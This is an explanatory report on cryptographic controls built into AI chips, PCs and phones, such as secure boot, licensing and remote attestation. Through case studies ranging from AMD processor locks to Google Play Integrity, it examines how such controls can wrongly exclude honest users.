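# Built-in governance mechanisms in AI chips and computing infrastructure and their exclusion risks

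## How a machine decides what it will run and for whom

A built-in control is a rule that a chip, an operating system or a communication protocol enforces or checks without a person deciding each case. Such rules are already common. An iPhone will not install an unauthorised application, many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives these three examples and proposes putting similar rules into AI accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models.

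A rule built into a device stays there after the sale, which makes it useful to a government that wants smuggled chips to stop working. But a mistake in the rule affects every device that carries it, including those whose owners the rule's makers did not consider. How such mistakes arise depends on what the machine checks.

### Signatures, certificates and the key in the silicon

Nearly all of these controls depend on digital signatures. The signer first makes a key pair, which consists of two related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that can go to anyone. To sign a file, the signer runs it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short string of bits called a hash. The signer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the file. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to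 check that the signature fits. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the check fails. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the rulebook for US federal agencies, anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

A valid signature shows that a particular private key was used to sign this exact file, but not whose key it was. To establish that, the recipient needs a certificate, a small signed file in which a third party, the certification authority, states that a public key belongs to a named person, firm or device. *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) points out that the authority vouches for the link between name and key, not for the character of the named party. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on, until the chain reaches a key that the recipient's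 device already holds and accepts without further proof.

Certificates expire, but an authority can also revoke one early, for instance after a thief copies the private key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's certificate standard, describes a signed list of revoked serial numbers that the authority reissues every hour, day or week. Online services can provide more current revocation information, but the device must trust the service and be able to reach it.

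Where the first trusted key is stored determines how hard the rule is to remove. If an application does the check, whoever controls the operating system can edit the application, delete the check or feed it a false answer. If the operating system does the check, whoever controls the firmware can tamper with it in the same way. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in its memory when the power is off. Attackers do target firmware. LoJax, malware that came to light in August 2018, sat in the firmware and survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, according to NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security*.

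The chain of checks starts with a root of trust, a key and code fixed in hardware. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that the CHIPS Alliance documents, stores a hash of the manufacturer's public keys in a 384-bit register of fuses, which can be set only once. In a process usually called secure boot, the fixed code checks the first piece of firmware against the manufacturer's key when the power comes on, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. An owner can't remove this check by editing a file. They would need to find a flaw in the fixed code, steal the signing key or attack the silicon with laboratory equipment. These are all much harder, though physical attacks are getting easier every year because, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the necessary electron microscopes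 and ion beams keep getting cheaper.

### One request, from start to finish

An admission check puts these parts together. In its simplest form it is a conjunction:

*allow = (signature valid) AND (credential not revoked) AND (rule met)*

Every condition must be true. In practice, each one requires several checks. Van Oorschot, for example, lists seven steps for validating a certificate. The rule about what to allow is separate from whether the certificate is valid. He compares this to a border, where a country may accept that a passport is genuine and still refuse to let the traveller in.

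In CNAS's design for AI chips, a hardened security module on each data-centre chip stops the chip from running unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date and its operating licence (a signed, expiring permission), where one applies, is current. For example, a university laboratory that wants to train a weather model on 64 such chips might hold a licence that runs until 30 June and allows clusters of up to 256 chips.

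At power-on, the module hashes the firmware, verifies its signature against the manufacturer's key and confirms that the version is current. It then reads the licence, which has a valid signature from the licensing authority and names this particular chip. The chip can prove its identity because it holds a private key whose matching public key is listed in a registry, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend. The licence has not reached its 30 June expiry date, and its serial number is not on the latest revocation list. Finally, the module checks the limit on the number of chips. The job needs 64 and the limit is 256, so the training run starts.

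The chips stay off if the laboratory postpones a firmware update, if the renewal arrives a day late, on 1 July, or if a clerk enters the wrong serial number in the revocation list. The weather model is the same in each case, but the chips run it only if every condition is true. Each new condition therefore adds a way to refuse an honest user. If each of *n* conditions wrongly comes out false with a small probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *n* × *p*. Ten conditions that each wrongly come out false once in a thousand requests will block about one honest request in a hundred.

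Sometimes a term has no value because the device cannot reach the revocation service. The designer has to decide in advance whether the check will then refuse (fail closed) or allow (fail open). Van Oorschot regards failing open as a breach of the principle of safe defaults, since an attacker who blocks the service could get a revoked certificate accepted. That reasoning is sound where attackers are the main worry, but for the weather modellers, failing closed means that an outage at someone else's site stops their work. Credentials that last only a few days make revocation almost unnecessary, but the device still depends on a distant server because it has to fetch a new credential every few days.

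### Why AI chips attract such rules

Governments could regulate AI more easily through chips than through data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and can cross borders undetected. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and the quantities needed for frontier training are hard to obtain. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023 (about one in 400,000). Very few firms can supply them. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands sells essential chipmaking machines. A rule built into a handful of chip designs would cover most large training runs without affecting phones or cars.

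O'Gara and colleagues conclude from this that regulators can probably tailor such rules to have little effect outside AI. That seems right for chips as a whole, but it is less reassuring for people who own AI chips, since startups and academic researchers use the same hardware as frontier developers. The rules may also affect more hardware over time, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. A rule that targets a capability therefore has to cover smaller and smaller machines, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that regulators might eventually have to consider cheaper and more widespread hardware.

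### What exists and what is only on paper

Policy proposals often mention chip meters, off-switches and location checks together, as if all of them were ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) groups 20 mechanisms into three functions and also sorts them by how close they are to working.

| Function | Purpose | Number | Deployable now, for example | Still in research or speculative, for example |
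|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Show how people use computing power | 7 | Cloud billing records, power metering | On-chip counting of operations |
| Verification | Confirm that a claim about that use is true | 6 | Physical inspection | Proof of how a model was trained |
| Enforcement | Prevent or penalise forbidden use | 7 | Cloud providers closing accounts, export controls | Off-switches in the hardware |

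Ansari rated readiness on a scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in service. "Currently deployable" mechanisms (levels 7 to 9) exist as a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms (4 to 6) need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that require "R&D" (2 and 3) are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones (1) also lack a clear route to one. A mechanism can fall into two categories. For example, checking a chip's location by software is near-term, but a version that withstands serious tampering still requires R&D.

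The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A government can do much to regulate domestic firms with billing records, identity checks on cloud customers and the power to close accounts. Rival states would not trust each other's records, so they would want chips that meter their own use, cryptographic proof of what a training run involved and off-switches that work without anyone's cooperation. Ansari places all three in the R&D group.

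Physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment are exceptions in the same ratings. Inspection is ready now, the equipment controls are partly in force, and both belong to the core of Ansari's treaty regime. The taxonomy also covers much more than built-in controls. Every enforcement measure it rates as deployable today works through companies and officials. It rates every measure in which the chip itself would block an operation as R&D or below.

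The new features may not be widespread before the power to impose them weakens. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and Ansari allows another four years before enough chips carry them. Counting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and spring 2034. The power to impose such features depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and Ansari expects that advantage to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These estimates are rough. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, without input from an expert panel, and secret work inside chip firms or intelligence agencies may be further along.

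### Intended and wrongful exclusion

A check that refuses someone may be working as intended. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Had the chips stopped working on arrival, the exclusion would have been intended, because the rule was meant to keep such chips out of China. Wrongful exclusion is the refusal of a person, device or computation that a rule's stated purpose did not target. According to CNAS, ordinary export controls already exclude many harmless users because they apply regardless of who will use a chip or for what.

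Whether an exclusion is intended depends here on the rule's own purpose. Refusing a Chinese buyer is therefore intended under the export controls, even though someone who thinks the controls are unjust will object to it. A weakness of this definition is that officials can stretch a purpose as broad as "national security" to cover almost anyone.

Wrongful exclusion has four sources. One is a mistaken match, where a check wrongly identifies an innocent party as a target. Ansari reports that classifiers can recognise AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool them. But suppose that 100 of the 10,000 jobs in a data centre are training runs that a rule targets, and that the classifier errs on 5% of each group. It will flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs will be innocent.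 Detection by power use alone could do worse, because climate simulations also draw heavy power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of that method's false positive rate.

An honest party may also be unable to produce the required proof. A browser may reject a genuine website because its self-signed certificate has no chain to a key the browser trusts. For an AI chip, the proof might be a device key that matches an ownership record, and a second-hand chip whose seller never updated the record would look much like a stolen one. An older chip may also fail because some cryptographic methods are built into its circuits, and Ansari notes that once a method becomes too weak to accept, the owner has to replace the hardware.

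Rules can also be widened after deployment. CNAS presents this as an advantage, because regulators could send out a change in export rules as a software update. In October 2023 the United States extended its year-old chip controls to certain consumer graphics cards and to dozens more countries. Export rules of this kind govern shipments, but a built-in control could apply the same change to a chip that its owner had bought lawfully years before. The owner would be wrongly excluded if the rule had widened but its purpose had not. This will often be the case. Ansari cites research which found that lowering computing thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

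The fourth source is a failure of the checking service itself. If a licence server goes down and the chips are designed to stop when they cannot reach it, every valid licence holder who needs a response from it loses access at once. Faulty sensors similarly cut off access one chip at a time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tamper-detecting enclosures could disrupt training even if false alerts are rare for any single chip. If each chip gave one false alert every 10,000 days (about 27 years), a cluster of 100,000 chips would average ten a day.

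## Signed firmware and authenticated parts

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, which include the H100, run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents this as a protection for customers who process health or financial data on someone else's computers and need to know that nobody has altered the hardware. The signing requirement also matters for any rule a government might later put into these chips, because owners who could load their own firmware could leave the rule out. PCs and graphics cards have had similar checks for more than a decade, so there is already a record of whom such checks exclude.

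### From the fuses to the operating system

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU contains a small, separate security processor that starts when the power comes on. Its first instructions are in read-only memory, where no software can change them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver on the host computer then sends this processor the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a signature and the public key for checking it. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the main firmware that manages the GPU. Hardware prevents anyone from changing the loaded firmware until the next reset. The previous generation, Ampere, needed more stages, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the same kind of chain.

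The public key arrives with the firmware, so an attacker could send a malicious program with a matching key of their own. To prevent this, a chip with a design such as Caliptra hashes the key it receives and compares the result with the hash that the manufacturer burned into the fuses. An attacker's key produces a different hash, so the chip rejects it before checking the signature. Storing a hash also takes less space than storing the key. The keys in Nvidia's boot messages are about 3,000 bits long, while Caliptra's fused hash is 384 bits.

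A PC needs a more flexible arrangement because its owner may want an operating system from any of several suppliers. Its firmware therefore keeps lists of signers in memory that authorised parties can rewrite. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy with a platform key at the top, usually owned by the hardware manufacturer, and key enrolment keys below it. Anyone who holds a key enrolment key can change the lists of accepted and revoked signers. Microsoft holds one for most PCs and issues the revocations.

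When the PC starts, the firmware checks the signature of the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) against both lists. The PC halts if the bootloader is unsigned, if its signature matches no accepted certificate or if the certificate has been revoked. Otherwise the bootloader runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks the drivers for the PC's hardware.

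A failed check does not always stop the whole machine. Some graphics cards still work without the right firmware, but slowly, because only some of their functions require signed firmware. The check tests who signed a program, not what the program does, so code from an honest author who lacks an accepted key fails in the same way as malware.

### Processors that work in only one brand of server

In 2018 the hardware review site ServeTheHome put a low-end AMD EPYC server processor into a Dell machine and then found that the processor no longer worked in the site's other test systems. Its 2020 article, *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, traced the problem to a feature called Platform Secure Boot.

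AMD explained the feature in a statement to ServeTheHome. Every processor leaves the factory unlocked. The first time it runs on a motherboard with the feature enabled, one-time fuses inside the processor record the server maker's signing key. From then on, the processor works only on motherboards that use the same key, and nobody can reset the fuses. The feature is meant to protect against malware that hides in a server's start-up firmware, where the operating system could not detect it.

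Dell accepted that its customers could reuse the processors only in other Dell PowerEdge servers. It called moving them elsewhere "a rather limited use case" and preferred to err on the side of security. The use case probably is limited for companies that buy new servers, run them for three to five years and replace them whole. One such customer commented under the article that they did not care what happened to the chips afterwards. But the restriction matters to recyclers, resellers, small firms and hobbyists, who often buy the processor without the rest of the server. They are not trying to plant malware, so this is wrongful exclusion in the sense used here. The first owner also gets less money when reselling a locked processor.

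Neither AMD nor Dell said how many processors were locked, and outsiders would have difficulty counting them because a locked chip looks exactly like an unlocked one. Even vendors were confused, as when Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) confirmed to ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature and then corrected itself in September 2020. HPE puts its root of trust in its own management chip, so the processors in its servers stay unlocked.

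HPE's design is the best evidence that a vendor can authenticate its firmware without locking the processor to its own servers. HPE's and Dell's designs may not be equally secure against someone who can open the server and replace parts, and ServeTheHome did not test this. But Dell defended only secure boot in general and did not explain why the key had to go into the processor, the one expensive part that people commonly move between machines.

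The lock has since spread to workstations and office desktops. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that a buyer found the Threadripper Pro processors in Lenovo's ThinkStation P620 workstations worked only in Lenovo machines. The site's later *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* reports the same for ordinary office desktops.

Once a processor's fuses have blown, the only remedy is to find another machine from the same maker. ServeTheHome suggested a second irreversible setting that would mark a processor as permanently insecure and let it run anywhere. It noted that someone could sell such a chip to a buyer who needed a secure one, and thought a visible fuse on the outside might help. In the meantime, it advised resellers to record which machine each processor came from.

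### Nvidia's firmware and the Nouveau driver

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics cards. Volunteers and a few Red Hat employees wrote most of it, largely by working out how the hardware behaved, because Nvidia published little documentation. They also wrote their own firmware for some functions. In September 2014, the Nvidia engineer Andy Ritger told them in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that, starting with the Maxwell generation, some of the chip's functions would be available only to firmware signed by Nvidia (Ritger, 2014). The set of restricted functions was small, but he expected it to grow.

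The Nouveau developer Ben Skeggs asked whether outsiders would get "crippled" firmware. Ritger did not expect they would. He thought it best for Nvidia to publish exactly the files its own driver used, so that Nouveau would benefit from Nvidia's testing.

But Nvidia did not release the first signed files for the new Maxwell cards until almost 17 months later, with an apology for the delay. Courbot (2016), in *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, explained that Nvidia had built the loader specially for Nouveau. The loader could start the graphics engine but not yet the power-management processor, which also required signed firmware. Nvidia released the graphics files for the next generation, Pascal, about a year after launch. Conference slides from XDC, *Nouveau Status update* (2017), listed the power-management firmware as still missing.

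This mattered because a graphics card starts at a low clock speed and relies on its driver to raise it. Without the signed firmware, Nouveau could not raise the speed on these cards or, on many of them, control the fan needed to remove the extra heat. Ekstrand (2022), in *Introducing NVK*, wrote that most Nvidia cards ran at their minimum speed all the time under Nouveau and were slower than some of the basic graphics built into ordinary processors. Owners could still get full speed by installing Nvidia's own driver. The restriction excluded people who wanted or needed a driver whose code they could inspect and change, and there is no reliable count of them.

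Whether this was wrongful exclusion depends on how one reads the rule's purpose. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the purpose on current chips is to run only "authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". The rule targeted Nouveau's developers if it was meant to let only Nvidia write firmware, but not if it was meant to keep out corrupted firmware. The signature check alone did not cause the slow speeds, since Nvidia could have signed suitable firmware at any time. Courbot said the release was limited because Nvidia changes its driver and firmware together, while Linux has to keep old versions working indefinitely. Because the hardware required signed firmware, Nvidia's engineering priorities limited what everyone else could do with it.

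The situation improved when Nvidia redesigned its chips. Starting with the Turing generation in 2018, a processor on the card called the GSP took over much of the driver's work, including power management. It runs the same firmware whichever driver is in use, and Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship that firmware. Corbet (2023), in *A Nouveau graphics driver update*, reported that Nouveau could now run these cards at full speed. Developers merged support into Linux 6.7 in late 2023, about five years after the first Turing cards went on sale.

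Nouveau's developers still depend on Nvidia. The firmware's interface changes from version to version, many of its functions are undocumented, and each device needs two files of 20 to 30 megabytes. Relations are much better than in 2014, though Nvidia has kept the signature check in place throughout. Nvidia has published the source code of its own kernel driver, and Hubbard (2026), in *gpu*, posted 30 patches from Nvidia to add support for Hopper and Blackwell chips to Nova, a newer open-source driver.

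None of this helped the owners of older cards. Ekstrand (2025), in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, announced a modern graphics driver for three generations of cards that lack the GSP firmware, but wrote that most of them were "stuck forever at boot clocks". NVIDIA has since announced that its 580 series drivers will be the last to support these generations. The cards will still get quarterly security updates, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia drops Linux 590 driver support for GTX 900 and 10-series*. Owners who want new features after that will have to use the open driver, which runs most of these cards at a fraction of their full speed.

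### Microsoft's signature on other people's software

For Windows 8, released in 2012, Microsoft required PC makers who wanted its certification to ship their machines with secure boot switched on. Microsoft wanted to stop malware that loads before the operating system and can then hide from it. These PCs carried Microsoft's certificates, but generally none from the organisations that distribute Linux, so an ordinary Linux installation disc would no longer start on a new machine.

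Most of the large distributors asked Microsoft to sign a small program called shim, rather than asking every PC maker to add their keys or telling users to switch secure boot off. Shim contains the distributor's own key and uses it to check the rest of the system, so the distributor can update its kernel without going back to Microsoft. This has worked for most users, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that many manufacturers now also preload certificates from the Linux companies Canonical and Red Hat. But on a typical PC, Linux still relies on Microsoft, a competitor, to sign shim so that it can start under secure boot.

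Owners of PCs with Intel or AMD processors had another option, because Microsoft's rules required makers to let them switch secure boot off or enrol other keys, a form of owner override. For Windows devices with ARM processors, such as the Surface RT tablet of 2012, the rules forbade makers to allow either. Anyone who bought one and wanted to install Linux was shut out, and Microsoft offered no remedy, even after it ended support for the tablet's operating system in January 2023. Forbidding the override does protect an owner whom an attacker might trick into switching secure boot off, but that argument applies equally to ordinary PCs, where Microsoft required the override.

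#### The revocation update of August 2024

Linux users with a working, signed system could also lose access to it later. In August 2024, a Windows security update revoked old versions of GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux distributions use, because they had a flaw that let attackers bypass secure boot. PCs have little memory for storing revocations, so the update used generation numbers instead of listing every faulty file. Each bootloader component carries a number, and the PC stores the lowest one it will accept. One short entry can therefore block every older version.

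Microsoft had said the update would skip PCs with both Windows and Linux installed, but its detection missed some of them. On those machines Windows still started, but Linux stopped with an error message that included the words "Something has gone seriously wrong". Microsoft published no count of the affected PCs. Users could recover by turning secure boot off, starting Linux, deleting the new setting and turning secure boot back on. Microsoft left the setting out of its September update and released a permanent fix in May 2025, nine months after the problem began.

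Because the flaw was real, an update that spared every old bootloader would have left attackers a way in. But the error was harmful because Microsoft revoked a bootloader it did not distribute. A Linux distributor would have shipped the replacement first, whereas Microsoft could only guess which PCs would need one, and it guessed wrong for some.

#### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original secure boot certificates dated from 2011 and had a planned life of about 15 years. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) gives the usual reason for such limits, that ageing keys become a weak point. Notebookcheck listed three expiry dates in 2026: 24 June for the key that authorises changes to the lists of allowed and blocked software, 27 June for the certificate for other companies' software, and 19 October for the Windows bootloader certificate. Microsoft began sending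 replacements through Windows Update in January.

Microsoft said that PCs with expired certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, whereas an expired website certificate normally produces an immediate warning. The PCs therefore fail open, at least for software they already accept. However, a PC without the new certificates cannot receive new entries for its lists of accepted and revoked signers, so it can no longer block a bootloader that is later found to be dangerous.

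A PC that holds only the 2011 certificates can start to reject new software later, as suppliers increasingly sign only with the 2023 ones. Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* reports Microsoft's warning that some software, drivers and newer versions of Windows may eventually fail to load. Old machines are most at risk. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* notes that PCs still on Windows 10 do not get the new certificates unless they are enrolled in Microsoft's extended security programme, because ordinary support ended in October 2025. Their owners can often switch secure boot off and keep using them, but they lose its protection. An AI chip with a similar check that could not be switched off would be unable to run new software once its certificates were out of date.

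### Parts that have to prove they are genuine

Manufacturers use the same kind of check on components. Apple paired the fingerprint sensor in each iPhone 6 home button with that phone's security processor. An independent repair shop could replace a broken button but could not pair the new sensor. The repaired phone often worked normally until its owner installed a software update, which checked the pairing, displayed "error 53" and left the phone unusable.

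Apple said in its defence that a malicious sensor could give a thief access to the part of the phone that protects fingerprint data and authorises payments. This is a good reason to distrust an unknown sensor, but a weak one for disabling the whole phone. In February 2016 Apple apologised and released software that revived the phones. It said the check was a factory test that was never meant to affect customers. Fingerprint recognition stayed off on phones with an unpaired sensor, which dealt with the threat while letting owners use the rest of the phone. Designers of tamper responses for AI chips face a similar choice between shutting off one function and shutting off the whole chip.

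In June 2018, Australia's Federal Court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million in a case brought by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Apple had told at least 275 Australian customers that they had no right to a remedy because someone else had repaired their device. Under Australian consumer law, an outside repair did not by itself remove that right. The court penalised Apple for the false statements, not for the check, so the case does not establish that such a check is illegal. Apple also contacted about 5,000 customers in Australia, a fairly small market, to offer compensation.

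The Scottish chip designer FTDI went further and altered other companies' hardware. Its chips connect older kinds of electronic equipment to a USB port, and counterfeits were common in hobbyists' circuit boards, cables and instruments. In October 2014 Windows Update distributed a new FTDI driver that sent each chip a series of commands. These had no effect on genuine chips but made counterfeits overwrite their own product number with zero. Computers then no longer recognised the device, even if the owner plugged it into a different machine.

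FTDI had a legitimate complaint, since the counterfeiters were using its identification number and its driver without paying for either. It also pointed out that the driver's licence terms warned that the driver could damage chips that were not genuine. But hardly anyone reads the terms of a driver that installs itself, and the counterfeiters had already been paid. Nobody knows how many devices stopped working, but the loss fell on people who had bought a finished product and had no practical way to inspect the chip inside, including manufacturers whose suppliers had deceived them.

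FTDI withdrew the driver within days, and users found that they could restore the product number with software. A driver the company released in early 2016 still checked for counterfeit chips. It left them intact but replaced the data passing through them with the words "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!". This was easier to diagnose and undo, though equipment that needed a temperature reading or a motor command would still receive the wrong data.

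## Remote attestation: proving to others what a machine is running

In remote attestation, a machine sends a verifier a signed statement of what it is and what it runs, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. With secure boot, by contrast, the machine blocks unapproved software by itself. A bank might use attestation to keep infected phones out of its payment system, and a regulator might use it to learn what a distant data centre is doing.

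In a September 2023 statement, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, explained how attestation differs from logging in. A login shows who the user is and works with any software that follows the protocol, whereas attestation restricts which software and hardware may take part, even when nobody doubts the user's identity.

### One exchange, step by step

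Suppose a customer opens a bank's app on a phone. The phone did the first step, measurement, while it was starting up. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, or of the key that signed it, and each stage of the start-up measures the next before running it. On a PC, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps the results in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. For each new measurement, the chip joins it to the old value and hashes the two together:

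*new value = hash(old value, measurement)*

The final value therefore depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces started. Malware that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

The bank's server then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The phone's security hardware puts the nonce and the measurements into one message and signs it with a private key that never leaves the hardware. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a healthy phone's answer and replay it from an infected one.

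The server checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to a root key that it trusts, and confirms that nobody has revoked a certificate in the chain. It now knows that the statement is authentic and recent. Only then does it compare the measurements with a list of approved values:

*accept = (signature and certificates valid) AND (nonce matches) AND (measurements on approved list)*

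The first two conditions keep out forgeries and replays, and the third excludes particular software. A secure operating system that nobody has put on the list meets the first two conditions but fails the third, just as a malicious system would.

Whether GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, passes attestation depends on the service's list of accepted systems. An Android phone's hardware reports a boot state of "Verified" for the phone maker's own system and "SelfSigned" for a system signed with another key, along with that key's fingerprint. A bank that accepts only "Verified" will refuse GrapheneOS. In its *Attestation compatibility guide*, GrapheneOS asks services to accept "SelfSigned" too, provided the fingerprint matches one of the 21 it publishes, one for each supported phone model. Because these are fingerprints of keys, the bank would have to update its list only when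 a new model came out, not with every software update.

Root keys need similar upkeep. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* announced a new root certificate that would start signing Android's attestation chains on 1 February 2026. A service that had not added it to its trusted roots would reject genuine phones whose chains ended in that certificate.

### The trusted-computing dispute of 2002 and 2003

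People argued about who should control such lists before smartphones existed. In 2002 an Intel-led alliance was promoting the chip that became the TPM, and Microsoft announced Palladium, a set of Windows features that would build on it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson attacked both plans that June in *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002). His expanded version, *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), discussed the Trusted Computing Group, an alliance of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD.

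Anderson argues that when a file or online service opens only after attestation, whoever writes the approved list decides which software can open it, even on a computer someone else bought. A dominant software company could use this to keep its customers by making its word processor encrypt documents so that only attested copies of the same program could read them. Because switching would then cost customers more, the company could also raise its prices. Open-source software would suffer too. Anyone may change and rebuild such a program, but each changed copy has a new measurement and has to be approved again.

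The technology's defenders replied that Anderson had lumped together the chip, Palladium and digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what customers can do with music, films and other files. The chip only stored keys and measurements. It did not stop any program from running, and the owner could leave it switched off, a choice the Trusted Computing Group later made one of its principles. They compared the chip to encryption, which people can use for good or bad ends. They thought it fallacious to reject the chip because it could support DRM, since it could also protect the owner's passwords and encrypted files.

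The two sides mostly agreed on how attestation worked, but disagreed about whether an owner who may decline to attest has a real choice. Owners lose little by declining when few services ask for attestation, but they lose a great deal once banks, employers and governments ask for it.

Anderson's specific forecast has mostly not come true on PCs, though it fits phones better. Nearly every new PC has a TPM, which Windows 11 requires, but it is mostly used to protect disk encryption and login keys, and ordinary documents still open in competing programs.

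### Play Integrity and alternative Android systems

An Android app can request attestation directly from the phone's hardware or use Play Integrity, a service in which Google evaluates the phone and returns a verdict. Most apps do neither. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three verdict levels. Since May 2025, all three have relied on security hardware on phones with Android 13 or later.

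| Verdict | What the phone must show on Android 13 or later | Result for GrapheneOS |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device with hardware attestation; any operating system will do | Pass |
| Device | Its bootloader is locked and it runs a certified manufacturer's system | Fail |
| Strong | It meets the device level and has had security updates for all its parts within the past year | Fail |

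A certified device has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and shipped with Google's anti-malware software. GrapheneOS argues that it is more secure than the systems that pass, and that it fails only because it does not license Google's package of apps and services.

The strong verdict is a poor guide to security on older phones. Phones with Android 12 or older can still earn it without a recent security update (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Google estimated that the new update rule would cut strong verdicts by about 14.5% on Android 13 and later. Extending the rule to older versions would presumably have cut off many more people, so there is a case for exempting them. But a service that relies on the verdict may accept a phone with years of known flaws and refuse a fully updated one.

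On 30 November 2026, Keverenge reported that GrapheneOS users still could not make contactless payments with Google Wallet. Many Europeans can use their bank's own app or a service such as Curve Pay instead. North Americans, who make up about 35% of GrapheneOS users by the project's estimate, have few alternatives. Horne (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that some users also had trouble logging into the financial app Revolut in August. The GrapheneOS project called Revolut's security reasons implausible because the app still supported Android 9, released in 2018.

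The checks have spread beyond finance. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) records that Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS owners control their cars. The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet also requires Play Integrity, and users asked its developers in February 2025 to drop the requirement. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a similar request about the EU's age-verification app, objected to a plan to rely on both Google's and Apple's checks. Exclusion by a government app is harder to avoid than exclusion by a bank, because people can't switch to another government's service.

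A dispute in the Netherlands shows why a service might prefer Google's verdict. Users reported that ASN Bank's app began in mid-October 2026 to block some payments through Wero, a European payment system, on phones without Google certification. The app still opened and showed their accounts. The anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) describes a letter in which Wero's operator defended the check, writing that Android's own hardware attestation can prove where a key is stored, but not that the app or the running operating system is intact.

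GrapheneOS disagrees, and on the operating system it seems to be mostly right. Google describes hardware attestation as a strong signal that a phone started with intact software. But a measurement taken at start-up cannot detect a later infection, and Play Integrity combines it with other information, such as whether the app came from Google's store. The limits of the start-up measurement are a better reason to ask every phone for more evidence than to refuse a system whose keys the bank could add to its own list. In another letter, the operator explained more simply that it was concentrating on the most widely used platforms and accepted that this might exclude people who prefer others.

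These refusals are wrongful exclusions if the purpose is to stop fraud, since nobody has accused GrapheneOS users of being unusually fraudulent. The industry's old reply is correct about the mechanism. Google notes that Play Integrity does not block anyone and that each developer decides what to do with a verdict, and the same security hardware could be used to admit GrapheneOS. But Anderson correctly predicted what would happen in practice. Few services want to maintain their own list of approved systems, so they use the largest supplier's, and competitors have to license that supplier's software to get on it.

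A European project called Unified Attestation offers a different list. GrapheneOS rejects that list too, because phone sellers would manage it. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports GrapheneOS's view that companies that sell phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps.

### Games that refuse Linux

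Cheating programs for online games often run in the kernel, where ordinary software cannot detect them. Many anti-cheat programs therefore run there too. On Windows they benefit from Microsoft's control over which drivers may load, and some also check the TPM and secure boot. *Valorant* requires both on Windows 11. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, goes further and uses remote attestation, in which Microsoft's servers verify the state of the player's PC.

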